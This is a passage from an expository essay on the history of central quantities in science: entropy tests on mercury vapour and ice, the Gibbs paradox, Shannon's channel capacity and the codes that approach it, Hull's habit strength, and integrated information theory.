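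They tested the idea on mercury, for which they had the most complete data. In a closed vessel, mercury evaporates until its vapour reaches a certain pressure. At that pressure, the entropy of a mole of vapour equals the entropy of a mole of liquid plus L/T, where L is the heat needed to evaporate it. The liquid's entropy comes from adding up heat measurements from near absolute zero upward. The vapour's entropy comes from the count, and depends on the pressure. Setting the two sides equal predicts the pressure.

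By modern figures, a mole of liquid mercury at 25°C has an entropy of 75.90 joules per kelvin. Evaporating it takes 61,380 joules, which adds 205.87 joules per kelvin, so the vapour's entropy must be 281.77. The Sackur–Tetrode equation gives that value at a pressure of 0.264 pascals, less than three millionths of an atmosphere, and the measured vapour pressure is within about 1 per cent of this.

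The original test was rougher. Tetrode and Sackur both had to use a model of Nernst's for the heat capacity of solid mercury. Tetrode let the cell be z times h and looked for the z that fitted the data, hoping for 1. In March 1912 he got about 0.07. In July he published a correction of numerical mistakes and got about 1. In a paper received that October, Sackur reported agreement with the measured vapour pressures to within 30 per cent, although his derivation contained an error that would by itself make h 28 per cent too low. His earlier comparison with neon and argon had gone less well.

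The revision was right, although it is fair to be suspicious when a revised figure lands on the expected value, as with Birge's correction to the speed of light. Grimus repeated Tetrode's calculation with modern vapour pressures at 75 temperatures and got z = 1.003, where the expected value is 1, with the main uncertainties at 0.004 and 0.005. This agreement is strong evidence because Planck's constant, h, came from radiation, so nobody could adjust it to fit mercury. But Tetrode's check came 47 years after Clausius named entropy, and it needed h, which was unknown in 1865.

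### The entropy missing from ice

The two routes gave different values for water. Giauque had been testing the third law since he was a student and already knew of exceptions. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir, his doctoral work on glycerol showed that the law does not apply directly to glasses, whose molecules stay disordered at low temperatures.

In 1933 Giauque and Ashley calculated the entropy of water vapour from its spectrum, which shows how the molecules rotate and vibrate, and therefore which states to count. The result was about one calorie per mole per kelvin higher than the figure from heat measurements. Giauque and Stout tested whether giving the ice more time to settle would close the gap. They sealed 72 grams of very pure ice in a copper vessel and cooled it from its freezing point to 90 K over 156 hours. They later cooled it with liquid hydrogen and warmed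 it from about 15 K to the melting point, which took another 80 hours. Their sum for water vapour at 25°C and one atmosphere was as follows.

| Step | Entropy added (calories per mole per kelvin) |
|---|---|
| Ice from 0 to 10 K, by formula | 0.022 |
| Ice from 10 K to the melting point | 9.081 |
| Melting | 5.257 |
| Water from the melting point to 25°C | 1.580 |
| Evaporation | 35.220 |
| Compression to one atmosphere, with a small gas correction | −6.884 |
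| Total | 44.28 ± 0.05 |

An improved calculation from the spectrum gave 45.10. Even with slow cooling, 0.82 calories per mole per kelvin were missing.

To explain the gap, Giauque and Ashley had suggested that water molecules come in two forms, ortho and para, and that both persist in cold ice. This would make the gap 1.03. In *The Structure and Entropy of Ice and of Other Crystals* (1935), Linus Pauling proposed instead that the hydrogen atoms in ice are partly disordered and stay that way.

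His count is short enough to do by hand. In ice, each oxygen atom has four oxygen neighbours, with one hydrogen on the line to each. That hydrogen sits closer to one end of the line than to the other. A mole of ice has N molecules and 2N hydrogens, so if each hydrogen could choose its end freely there would be 2²ᴺ arrangements. But every oxygen must have exactly two hydrogens close to it, because the molecules are still H₂O. Of the 16 ways to place the four hydrogens around one oxygen, only six satisfy this rule, just as only six of the 16 arrangements in the box had two molecules on each side. Treating the oxygens as independent, as *Calculation of the Residual Entropy of Ice Ih by Monte Carlo simulation* (2020) sets out, gives

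W = 2²ᴺ × (6/16)ᴺ = (3/2)ᴺ.

The entropy is then R log(3/2), or 0.806 calories per mole per kelvin. This is well within the uncertainty of the measured value, 0.82 ± 0.05, whereas the ortho–para figure differs from the measured value by about four times the uncertainty.

Pauling knew there was a gap, but the best figure for its size at the time, about one calorie according to Giauque and Stout, favoured the rival explanation, so his count could easily have failed. *A connection between the Ice-type model of Linus Pauling and the three-color problem* (2020) instead attributes the figure of 0.82 to the 1933 paper, which would mean that Pauling knew what number he had to reach.

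Pauling's value is not exact, because the lines between the oxygens form closed loops and so the oxygens are not quite independent. Lars Onsager and a colleague showed that 3/2 is a lower bound, and in the 1960s John Nagle calculated the residual entropy as 0.8145 ± 0.0002. The 1936 measurement cannot distinguish this from Pauling's value, and *Residual Entropy of Ordinary Ice from Multicanonical Simulations* challenged experimenters to measure the gap about ten times more accurately. Theorists were still refining the count in 2025, when *Equivalence of residual entropy of hexagonal and cubic ices* examined whether two crystal forms of ice have the same residual entropy.

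Ice is still an exception to the simple form of the third law. Pauling attributed the gap between the two routes to frozen disorder, and his explanation can be tested because it requires a particular amount of disorder. A gap of 0.3 or 1.5 would have ruled it out. Without a predicted amount, chemists could blame any gap on frozen disorder, and no measurement would count against the theory.

### The Gibbs paradox

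Both definitions leave something for the user to decide. Boltzmann's W is the number of arrangements compatible with what is fixed about the body, and the user must choose what counts as fixed. The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs found an example of this in the 1870s.

A partition separates half a mole of one gas from half a mole of another at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the partition lets each gas spread into twice its original volume, and the total entropy rises by R log 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. This holds for any two different ideal gases, however similar. But if both sides hold the same gas, the entropy does not rise. The molecules may move in the same way in both cases, so it seems odd that an arbitrarily small difference between the gases should raise the entropy by 5.76 joules per kelvin.

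Physicists usually answer that atoms of the same gas are identical, so swapping two of them does not produce a new arrangement. In 1912, Tetrode therefore divided the number of arrangements of N atoms by N!, the number of ways to reorder them. Jaynes accepted the usual answer and its basis in quantum theory in 1965, but later changed his mind. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), he argued that Gibbs had already solved the problem without quantum theory, in a passage so badly written that nobody had understood it.

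The solution depends on what it means to restore the original state. With two different gases, each kind of molecule has to return to its own side, which takes work. If there is only one gas, each side just needs the right amount at the right temperature and pressure. Putting the partition back achieves this and requires no work, even though most of the molecules may have changed places. The jump from 5.76 to 0 therefore reflects a change in what the experimenter is trying to restore, and doesn't require a sudden change in how the molecules move.

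### Entropy and the choice of variables

Jaynes concluded in 1965 that thermodynamics has no such thing as the entropy of a physical system, only the entropy of a system described by certain variables. His example was a crystal of Rochelle salt. An experimenter might control its temperature and pressure in one set of experiments, and its temperature, strain and electric polarization in another. The entropy is a different function in each case, so "the entropy of the crystal" has no meaning until the experimenter specifies the variables. Grad had made a similar point in 1961.

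In this comparison's terms, the list of variables is a reference choice, so two careful people can assign the same gas different entropies. This does not make entropy a poor central quantity, and Jaynes's 1992 paper explains why with a story about argon.

Suppose argon comes in two kinds that behave identically in every experiment anyone can do today. Chemists who mix them will record no change in entropy, and all their predictions will be correct. A century later, someone discovers a metal, whifnium, that lets one kind through and blocks the other. The blocked kind can then push a whifnium piston as it expands into the whole box. A second metal with the opposite property lets the other kind do the same. With half a mole of each kind at 300 K, each piston yields 864 joules of work. The total, 1,729 joules, equals the temperature times the 5.76 joules per kelvin of entropy that the later chemists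 assign to the mixing.

Both groups are right about the entropy change, though their values differ. It is zero for people who cannot separate the two kinds, since they can get no work from mixing them, and 5.76 for people who can. Jaynes compared this to fishing, where the number of fish someone can catch depends on what they know about fish, but the catch is still an objective fact.

Something similar happened with mercury. Nobody knew in 1912 that it has seven stable isotopes, so Sackur and Tetrode left out the entropy of mixing them. As Grimus points out, this did not affect their result, because the liquid and the vapour contain the same mixture and the missing term cancels in the difference between their entropies.

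Not everyone accepts Jaynes's account. McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, defends it but concedes that it has not reached most working physicists and teachers. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that away from equilibrium the thermodynamic entropy is Boltzmann's, which is defined for an individual system, rather than Gibbs's, which is defined for a collection of imagined copies. The two are very nearly equal for a large system in equilibrium, so the dispute does not affect engines, mercury or melting ice. Boltzmann's entropy still depends on a choice of variables, because someone has to decide which arrangements look alike on a large scale.

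Physicists can work with that choice because they can derive its consequences from the theory. Two experimenters who choose the same variables will measure the same entropy differences, and can use them to calculate how much work they can get by controlling those variables. If they add a variable, they can work out how the results will change and build a piston to check. Anyone who says that agency also depends on a frame would have to identify a comparable test of what changes when the frame does.

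The freedom to add variables could still protect the second law from all evidence if nobody ever had to find them. Someone who did not know about the two kinds of argon would see the pistons turn heat from the surroundings into work while the gas apparently stayed the same, which would seem to violate the law. Jaynes advised anyone who sees this to look for a missed variable before announcing that the law has failed. This is sensible advice, but the variable does have to be found. A hidden difference between two gases must affect something an experimenter can do, and the work obtained from it must equal TΔS.

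## Channel capacity, 1924 to 2009

### Measuring information without noise

A telegraph company can get more messages through a wire by sending signals faster or by using more kinds of signal. In *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed* (1924), the engineer Harry Nyquist looked for the signal shapes and codes that would carry the most "intelligence". He found that the greatest speed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of different signals (Electronic Design, *Harry Nyquist*). Each signal therefore carries twice as much with four strengths of current as with two, because log 4 is twice log 2, and only three times as much with eight.

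In 1928, Ralph Hartley of Bell Labs went further, pointing out that a system's capacity to transmit information implies "some sort of quantitative measure of information" (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*). As his measure, he used the logarithm of the number of possible messages. According to History of Information's *Hartley's Law*, he also proved that the total information a system can transmit is proportional to the range of frequencies it carries and to the transmission time.

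An engineer could use these formulas to work out how much information four strengths of current could carry, but not how many strengths a line could use. Random fluctuations, or noise, limit that number by blurring neighbouring strengths together. Without noise, a receiver could in principle tell a million strengths apart. In 1927 Nyquist worked out the mathematics of the noise caused by the random motion of electrons in a warm conductor, but neither he nor Hartley included noise in the measure of information.

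### Telephones and ciphers

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer who joined Bell Labs in 1941, supplied the missing theory. In an interview that Price (1984) published, Shannon said he started from Hartley's paper, which was good but left out noise, probability and the best way to encode a message. He began to treat messages as the output of a random process in 1940 and did much of the work at home during the war.

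According to Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987), Shannon's job at the time included cryptography, and one of his theorems lay behind SIGSALY, the scrambled telephone on which Churchill spoke to Roosevelt. Shannon said that information theory came first and that cryptography was "a way of legitimatizing the work", correcting Price's guess that the theory grew out of codebreaking. But the two were closely connected. Shannon copied part of his 1948 paper word for word from a secret 1945 cryptography report, and he said that his work on ciphers had led him back to information theory.

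Telephone engineering also contributed to the theory. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) opens by noting that new methods of transmission, such as turning speech into a stream of digits, let engineers use a wider band of frequencies to make up for a weaker signal, and that this had increased interest in a general theory. Norbert Wiener, W. G. Tuller and H. Sullivan independently reached formulas similar to one of Shannon's main results. The theory came well after the telegraph and telephone, but decades before the codes that could exploit it.

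### Entropy in bits

Shannon's entropy is the average improbability, in bits, of the symbols a source produces:

H = sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possible symbols, where p is the probability of each symbol.

In Shannon's example, a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their improbabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entropy is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 3/8, or 1.75 bits per letter. A code that gives every letter two binary digits needs 2,000 digits for 1,000 letters. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 takes 1,750 on average. Shannon proved that, over a long run, no code can use fewer binary digits per letter than the entropy, and that codes can always come arbitrarily close to it.

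The formula has the same form as the entropy of statistical mechanics, apart from the choice of unit. Shannon gave a second argument for it by listing three properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. It should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and come out the same whether someone makes a choice all at once or in stages. Only this formula has all three. But Shannon considered this argument unnecessary, and wrote that the "real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications", meaning the theorem about codes.

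### Mutual information and the 0.28-bit channel

Shannon introduced noise with the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1 in 100 of them wrong. The line transmits less than 990 bits of information a second, even though 990 digits arrive correctly. If correct digits were the measure, a line whose output had nothing to do with its input would transmit 500 bits a second, because half the digits would be right by luck, yet the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

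The mistake is to ignore the fact that the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon therefore subtracted the uncertainty that remains about the input once the receiver has seen the output. On his line this is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line carries 919 bits a second. In modern notation, the mutual information between an input X and an output Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the remaining uncertainty.

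Now take a much noisier line, which flips each digit with probability 0.2. This is an example of a binary symmetric channel. If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, the input has an entropy of 1 bit. After receiving a digit, the receiver knows that it is right with probability 0.8, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(0.2) = 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.722 bits.

The mutual information is 1 − 0.722, or about 0.28 bits per use of the line. It depends on both the noise and how often the sender transmits each symbol. A sender who transmits 0 nine times out of ten gets only 0.10 bits through per use.

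Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. For this line, using 0 and 1 equally often achieves the maximum, which is 0.28 bits per use. The 80 per cent mouse has the same table of probabilities, so if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's turn is also 0.28 bits.

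### The coding theorem

A sender can reduce errors from noise by repeating each digit and having the receiver take a majority vote. This works as follows on the line that flips a fifth of its digits.

| Times each digit is sent | Message digits per use of the line | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.104 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| 51 | 0.02 | 0.0000008 |

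Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, there are codes that make errors as rare as anyone likes. He described the natural expectation that the rate must fall toward zero as errors become rarer, and added, "This is by no means true." A sender on this line could transmit one message digit for every four uses, a rate of 0.25, with an error rate below one in a million or one in a billion. Reducing errors further requires encoding longer blocks of digits together, so the receiver has to wait longer, but the rate stays at 0.25.

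He also proved the converse. If a sender tries to transmit at 0.40 bits per use, the receiver is left with at least 0.12 bits of uncertainty per use, whatever the code. If less uncertainty remained, more than 0.28 bits per use would be getting through, and 0.28 is by definition the most any input can achieve.

To prove that good codes exist, Shannon chose codes at random. For example, on the same line, blocks of 10,000 digits at a rate of 0.25 allow 2²⁵⁰⁰ possible messages. Each message is assigned a block generated by 10,000 coin tosses, and both sender and receiver get the full list. The noise flips about 2,000 digits in a block, and flips more than 2,120 only about once in 700 blocks. The receiver therefore looks for an entry on the list that differs from the received block in at most 2,120 places.

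The correct entry will nearly always qualify, but a wrong entry might qualify too. Fewer than 2⁷⁴⁵³ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks are close enough to the received one, so each wrong entry has a chance of less than 2⁻²⁵⁴⁷ of being among them. There are fewer than 2²⁵⁰⁰ wrong entries, so the chance that any of them qualifies is below 2⁻⁴⁷, or less than one in 100 trillion. With longer blocks, the share of flipped digits stays closer to a fifth, and both kinds of failure become arbitrarily rare. These figures are averages over all the lists the coin could have produced, so at least one list must do at least as well as the average.

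The proof shows that good codes exist, but it doesn't produce a usable one. The list in this example has more than 10⁷⁵² entries, and the receiver would have to search it for every block. Shannon acknowledged that following the proof's method was generally impractical, and that nobody had found an explicit way to approach the limit except in trivial or special cases.

In one of Shannon's special cases, noise affects digits in blocks of seven. It either leaves a block alone or flips exactly one of its digits, with all eight possibilities equally likely. The receiver needs 3 bits to identify which of the eight happened, which leaves 4 of the 7 digits for the message. A code by his colleague Richard Hamming reaches this limit exactly. It adds three check digits to four message digits, and the three checks give the position of the error in binary.

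### Capacity of a telephone line

Voltages on a telephone line vary continuously, so Shannon extended the theory to continuous signals. For a line with a bandwidth of W hertz, a signal of average power S and Gaussian noise of power N spread evenly over the band, the capacity in bits per second is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N).

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise has a capacity of 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 29,900 bits per second. Doubling the signal power would add only about 3,000 bits per second. Doubling the bandwidth would double the capacity, if the ratio of signal to noise stayed the same.

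This formula settles the question Nyquist and Hartley had left open. On this line, noise limits each independent voltage reading to about 5 bits, as if the receiver could reliably tell 32 levels apart.

### Sixty years of codes

Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, describe finding practical codes that approached capacity as the field's central objective for the next half century. They measure progress by the "gap to capacity", which is how much more signal power a system uses than the theoretical minimum. The gap is given in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. Sending plain binary digits with one error in 100,000 leaves a gap of 7.8 dB, or about six times the minimum power. If bandwidth is unlimited, the gap is 11.2 dB.

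Although the field had its central quantity from the start, most researchers spent the first couple of decades on algebraic codes, trying to maximize a different quantity, the smallest number of digits in which any two blocks of a code differ. This was a sensible goal because that number determines how many errors the receiver is guaranteed to correct, but a code can approach capacity without a good worst-case guarantee, as long as it nearly always works. Three well-known early codes saved only 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 dB, partly because their receivers rounded each incoming voltage to 0 or 1 before decoding, which discarded information about which digits were doubtful. Such rounding generally loses 2 to 3 dB.

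Other researchers stayed closer to Shannon's random codes. In 1955 Peter Elias showed that almost all randomly chosen codes perform about as well as the best ones, and that codes with a simple structure perform as well on average as random ones. He also invented convolutional codes, in which each transmitted digit depends on a short run of recent message digits. By around 1970, engineers could decode these well enough to save about 6 dB, and NASA used them on spacecraft. The Voyager probes of 1977 combined a convolutional code with an algebraic one. Compact discs used algebraic codes to correct playback errors.

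Despite these successes, some coding theorists lost heart. At a workshop in Florida in April 1971, Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk, in which he compared coding theorists to rats kept too long in a pen. From the back of the room, Irwin Jacobs held up an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney think both had a point, since the algebraic approach was reaching diminishing returns and chips were about to make far more complicated decoders affordable. They estimate that technology was about a million times faster in 2006 than in 1971.

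In 1993, 45 years after Shannon published the limit, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes, the first practical codes to come within about 0.7 dB of it. The sender encodes the message twice, with the digits in a different order the second time. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two decoders repeatedly exchange estimates of how likely each digit is to be a 1.

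Researchers then returned to low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager, a student of Elias, had invented in the early 1960s. In these codes, many small groups of digits must each contain an even number of 1s, and the decoder uses the groups to revise its estimates of the digits. A company founded in 1962 had built products that used other codes by Gallager, but it never seriously considered using these. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues calculated that very long codes of this type could work within 0.0045 dB of the limit, using about 0.1 per cent more power than necessary. In simulation, a simpler version with blocks of ten million digits came within 0.04 dB.

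None of this proved in general that a practical code could reach capacity. *Channel polarization* (Arıkan, 2008), published in a journal in 2009, proved it for channels with two inputs. The basic step takes two uses of a channel and makes one better and the other worse. To send digits a and b over the line that flips a fifth of its digits, the sender transmits a + b (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and then b. The receiver works out a first, which is harder than before because an error in either transmission spoils it. Once a is known, the receiver has two separate readings of b. The two original uses carried 0.28 bits each, while a now gets 0.10 bits and b gets 0.46.

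*Polarization for arbitrary discrete memoryless channels* (2009) shows that repeating the step keeps the total capacity fixed but pushes nearly all the resulting channels towards either 0 bits or 1 bit, so the share that end up almost perfect must approach 28 per cent. The sender puts message digits on those and digits known in advance on the rest. Arıkan also showed that the work of encoding and decoding a block of N digits grows only in proportion to N log N. Strictly, these codes reach the highest rate possible when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, which for this line is the full capacity.

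### Capacity and the five questions

Of the central quantities so far, capacity has the clearest operational meaning. Carnot's theorem set a limit and described an ideal engine that would reach it. Shannon's theorem likewise set a limit and showed that codes could approach it. Engineers could calculate how far each code fell short, so the limit was useful long before anyone reached it. The definition of capacity ignores delay and the computation needed for decoding, which are the reasons it took so long to get close.

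Capacity is fixed except for its unit, which depends only on the base of the logarithm. The entropy of a continuous signal, however, also depends on how people measure the signal. Switching from volts to millivolts, for example, adds about 10 bits to the entropy of every reading. Shannon pointed out that capacity avoids this problem because it is a difference between two entropies, so the extra bits cancel. Capacity still depends on a reference choice, because someone has to decide what counts as the channel. A line whose receiver rounds every voltage to 0 or 1 has a lower capacity than the same line without the rounding. As with Jaynes's two kinds of argon, the theory predicts what difference the choice will make, and engineers can check the prediction by changing the receiver.

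Channel capacity is easy to find in simple cases. An engineer can measure how often a line flips digits, or how powerful its noise is, and put the result into a formula. Shannon had no general formula for arbitrary noise, but he proved upper and lower bounds that he thought were close enough for most purposes.

The evidence from independent methods concerns entropy more than capacity. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50 per cent redundant, ignoring structure that extends over more than about eight letters. One method was to calculate entropy from the frequencies of letters and words. Another was to delete letters from a text and ask someone to restore them. If the person could restore the text with half its letters deleted, at least half were unnecessary. A third method used results from cryptography. Shannon reported that all the methods gave figures near 50 per cent, but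 his paper doesn't include the individual results, so it is hard to judge how severe the test was.

It is less clear that the theory made a prediction that could have failed. The measured pressure of mercury vapour could have contradicted the prediction for it, but no experiment could refute the coding theorem, because it follows from its definitions. If somebody appeared to send data faster than a line's capacity, engineers would conclude that they had described the noise wrongly. Experiments can test whether a simple model of noise fits a real line, and the models fit well enough for engineers to build on them. Capacity is therefore accepted mainly because of a theorem, and a central quantity can apparently succeed without a risky prediction like Pauling's about ice.

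### "The Bandwagon"

Researchers in other fields soon wanted to use the same quantities. In 1953 *Fortune* magazine suggested that progress in peace and security in war might depend more on information theory than on Einstein's famous equation. Biologists proposed applying information theory to birdsong. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked whether the group should expand into management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

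Shannon replied in a short note called "The Bandwagon" (1956), which Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman quote in *TMI*, a chapter of their biography of him. He warned that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He said its main results were theorems with a very specific purpose, not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but said that applying them would take slow work with hypotheses and experiments, and was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". In *Claude E. Shannon*, Noll quotes Shannon's colleague John Pierce making the opposite point, that the theory "is not nonsense just because much nonsense has been written about it".

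The formula for mutual information gives a number for any two variables with known probabilities, but the coding theorem applies only when a sender can choose the inputs, use the channel many times and agree on a code with the receiver. Researchers who use the formula without those conditions, as some do with empowerment (the channel capacity from a system's actions to its later observations), need another reason to think the result matters.

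One problem with capacity is that it can be the same for a mouse that usually gets the cheese and one that usually misses it. Suppose an experimenter hides cheese on the left or right according to a code, and a colleague who can see only the mouse's turns writes them down. If the mouse has the same odds of turning toward the cheese on every trial, they can use it to send messages at any rate below its capacity of 0.28 bits per trial. A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 would have the same capacity, because the colleague could reverse every turn.

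## Cases that break the pattern, 1859 to 2025

Thermodynamics and information theory each had a central quantity and succeeded. Other theories had one and failed, or succeeded without one.

| | Succeeded | Failed or still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Had a central quantity | Thermodynamics, information theory | Hull's theory of learning, integrated information theory |
| Had none at first | Natural selection, computability theory | Vitalism |

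Vitalism is the kind of failure the rule of thumb predicts, since it held that living things contain a special force, which nobody could measure. Caloric could go in the top right box, because chemists carefully measured amounts of it although it does not exist. These cases are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate, though they can refute a strict rule.

### Clark Hull and habit strength

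Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to do for psychology what Newton had done for physics (Boakes, *Pavlov's Legacy*, 2023). According to the biographical entry *Hull, Clark Leonard*, he took Newton's postulates and theorems as his model. His *Principles of Behavior* (1943) contains sixteen postulates about how animals learn, based mainly on rats.

The central quantity is habit strength, which is how firmly an animal has linked a situation to a response, such as turning left at a fork. In Hull's theory only reward builds habits, and a reward is anything that reduces a drive such as hunger. Hull measured habit strength in "habs", with 100 habs as the maximum:

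habit strength = 100 × (1 − 10⁻ⁱᴺ),

where N is the number of rewarded trials and i is the animal's learning rate. The textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* reports that Hull found i to be 0.0305 in one experiment. At that rate, a rat has 6.8 habs after one trial, about 50 after 10 and about 75 after 20. Each trial closes about 7 per cent of the remaining gap.

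A trained rat that isn't hungry will not run for food, so Hull multiplied habit strength by drive to get "reaction potential", the strength of the tendency to respond. In made-up units of drive, the theory predicts that a rat with 10 rewarded trials and a drive of 3 will respond about as strongly as one with 20 trials and a drive of 2. The theory got some things right, including that hungrier rats respond more vigorously and that rewards work less well after a delay.

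*Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, which Hull wrote in 1949, describes how he found his equations. When the system seemed to lack a law, he searched the literature for an experiment in which only the relevant factor varied, plotted the results and fitted an equation to them. He then tried the equation in other situations and revised it if it failed. His account of hunger, which came largely from one doctoral thesis, had drive peaking after about 59 hours without food. His last postulate let the constants in his equations vary between species, between individuals, and in the same animal at different times.

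That may well be true of animals, but it meant that a constant from one experiment was little help in predicting the results of the next. In *Control*, a history of behaviourism, Mills recounts how the psychologist Ernest Hilgard checked Hull's predictions for rats that had to press a series of buttons to get food. The logic was sound, but Hull had no basis for choosing the values of his constants, so he could not predict any numbers. Another critic counted at least ninety factors that affected rats' errors in complicated mazes, and asked how useful a theory with ninety special conditions would be.

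The shape of the learning curve was also in doubt. In Hull's equation, habits grow fastest on the first trial. His closest ally, Kenneth Spence, pointed out that most conditioning experiments gave S-shaped curves, which start slowly, and Hull himself had published such curves. Mills concludes that Hull ignored this evidence because he wanted an equation that would give exact predictions.

### Learning without reward

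The best-known evidence against Hull predates his book by 13 years. In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik let hungry rats explore a maze for ten trials with no food at the end. N in Hull's equation was still 0 after these trials, so the rats should have formed no habit. But once the experimenters provided food, the rats were soon running the maze as well as rats that had found food there from the start, an effect psychologists call latent learning.

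The textbook chapter describes several other awkward results:

- Rats learned a response to get saccharin, which has no food value and so cannot satisfy a need for food.
- When Leo Crespi cut a reward from 64 pellets to 16, his rats immediately responded less vigorously, although in Hull's theory a habit can never weaken.
- Rats that had learned to run through a maze could also swim through it, although Hull thought that animals learned particular muscle movements.
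- Monkeys learned responses just to get a look at a laboratory or a parking lot.

Hull changed the theory in response to such results. He decided that a reward need only reduce the sensations that go with a drive, such as hunger pangs, which might let saccharin count as a reward. He also dropped the idea that bigger rewards build stronger habits, and represented the size of the reward with a new multiplier, K. By 1949 reaction potential was the product of five terms. The psychologist Sigmund Koch, whom *Hull, Clark Leonard* quotes, thought the 1951 version amounted to "an essentially new theory".

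With K in the formula, a defender could say that some slight reward, such as getting out of the maze, had built the habit in Tolman and Honzik's rats, and that food merely raised K. But if almost anything can count as a reward, the theory no longer predicts when animals will learn. The chemists in Jaynes's story about argon also saved a law by adding a variable, but theirs had to yield a definite amount of work that anyone could check with a piston. Hull typically fitted equations for new variables to published data and had no comparable outside check on them.

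Hull died in 1952 with his system unfinished. Critics showed that some of his postulates rested on very weak evidence, and even Spence complained of "the many stupid things" in Hull's last book. Psychologists moved on to theories in which animals have expectations and mental maps.

Yet Hull's theory prompted more experiments than any other of its kind in America between 1930 and 1950. Part of it also survived, much as Carnot's theorem outlived the caloric theory. According to the textbook chapter, Hull's growth equation closely resembles the later Rescorla–Wagner rule. In both, each trial closes a share of the remaining gap.

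### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a physical system is conscious to the extent that it has a large value of Φ (phi). Φ measures how much the parts of a system affect one another, and it has several competing definitions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014), sets out an early one:

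1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Keep B's present state fixed, set A's at random, and calculate the entropy, in bits, of B's next state. This shows how much A affects B.
3. Do the same with A and B exchanged, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the one with the smallest total relative to the size of its smaller part. That total is Φ.

If two cells each hold a digit from 0 to 4 and never change it, neither affects the other and Φ is 0. The cells do affect each other if, at each step, the digits a and b become a + b and a + 2b, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. When b is fixed and a is random, the second cell is equally likely to hold any of the five digits, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. The same is true of the first cell when a is fixed and b is random, so Φ is 4.64 bits, the maximum for two such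 cells.

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. Neuroscientists do not have a full map of its connections, and they would also have to choose whether to record if each neuron is firing, how fast it is firing, or the levels of various chemicals. Each choice could give a different Φ. Even if they settled all of this, the number of possible divisions would be a problem, because it doubles with every added element and reaches about 10⁹⁰ for a network of just 300 neurons. Aaronson conjectures that no fast method can even approximate Φ in general.

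Aaronson's main objection would still apply even if Φ were easy to compute. The two-cell rule treats a and b as the coefficients of a polynomial, a + bx, and replaces them with the polynomial's values at x = 1 and x = 2. The same method works for any number of cells if the digits range up to a large enough prime. Every part of the output then depends as heavily as possible on every part of the input. This makes polynomials good for correcting errors, and CD players use codes based on them. With about 10¹⁴ cells, which Aaronson thinks existing computers could handle, a system that only evaluates a polynomial would have a larger Φ than any plausible estimate for a human brain.

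He also found that the definition could give odd results. In his first version of the system, every division tied for the minimum in step 4, so Φ had no single value. He broke the tie by making half the outputs copies of the other half. This made the system less integrated but gave Φ a definite, very large value.

Tononi wrote a 14-page reply, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi noted that Aaronson had not used the latest version of the theory, but he accepted Aaronson's main conclusion that, according to the theory, a large enough network of simple logic gates is conscious, even if the gates are arranged in a regular grid and do nothing intelligent.

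This reply is consistent, but it leaves little to test the theory against. Aaronson had argued that people can judge such a theory only by clear cases, such as humans and rocks, because, as his 2019 talk *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* puts it, there is no independent "consciousness-meter". Common sense can be wrong, but people trust thermometers over their own sense of hot and cold only because thermometer readings matched touch in the clear cases and roughly matched each other. Φ has no comparable record of matching clear cases or other measures.

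In April 2025 *Nature* published a test that supporters of integrated information theory had designed with supporters of a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. In the rival theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. The research group, the Cogitate Consortium, showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity with scanners or with electrodes inside the skull.

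Tononi's side had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized for as long as the image was visible. The activity lasted that long, but the researchers did not find sustained synchrony. The rival theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing.

The experiment tested claims about where and when brain activity should occur, and nobody calculated Φ. The results therefore support or undermine Tononi's theory only under further assumptions about which brain areas have a high Φ. The theory remains in dispute, and in September 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023) describes that week's argument, including the neuroscientist Steve Fleming's concerns about how the science press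 had portrayed the early results.

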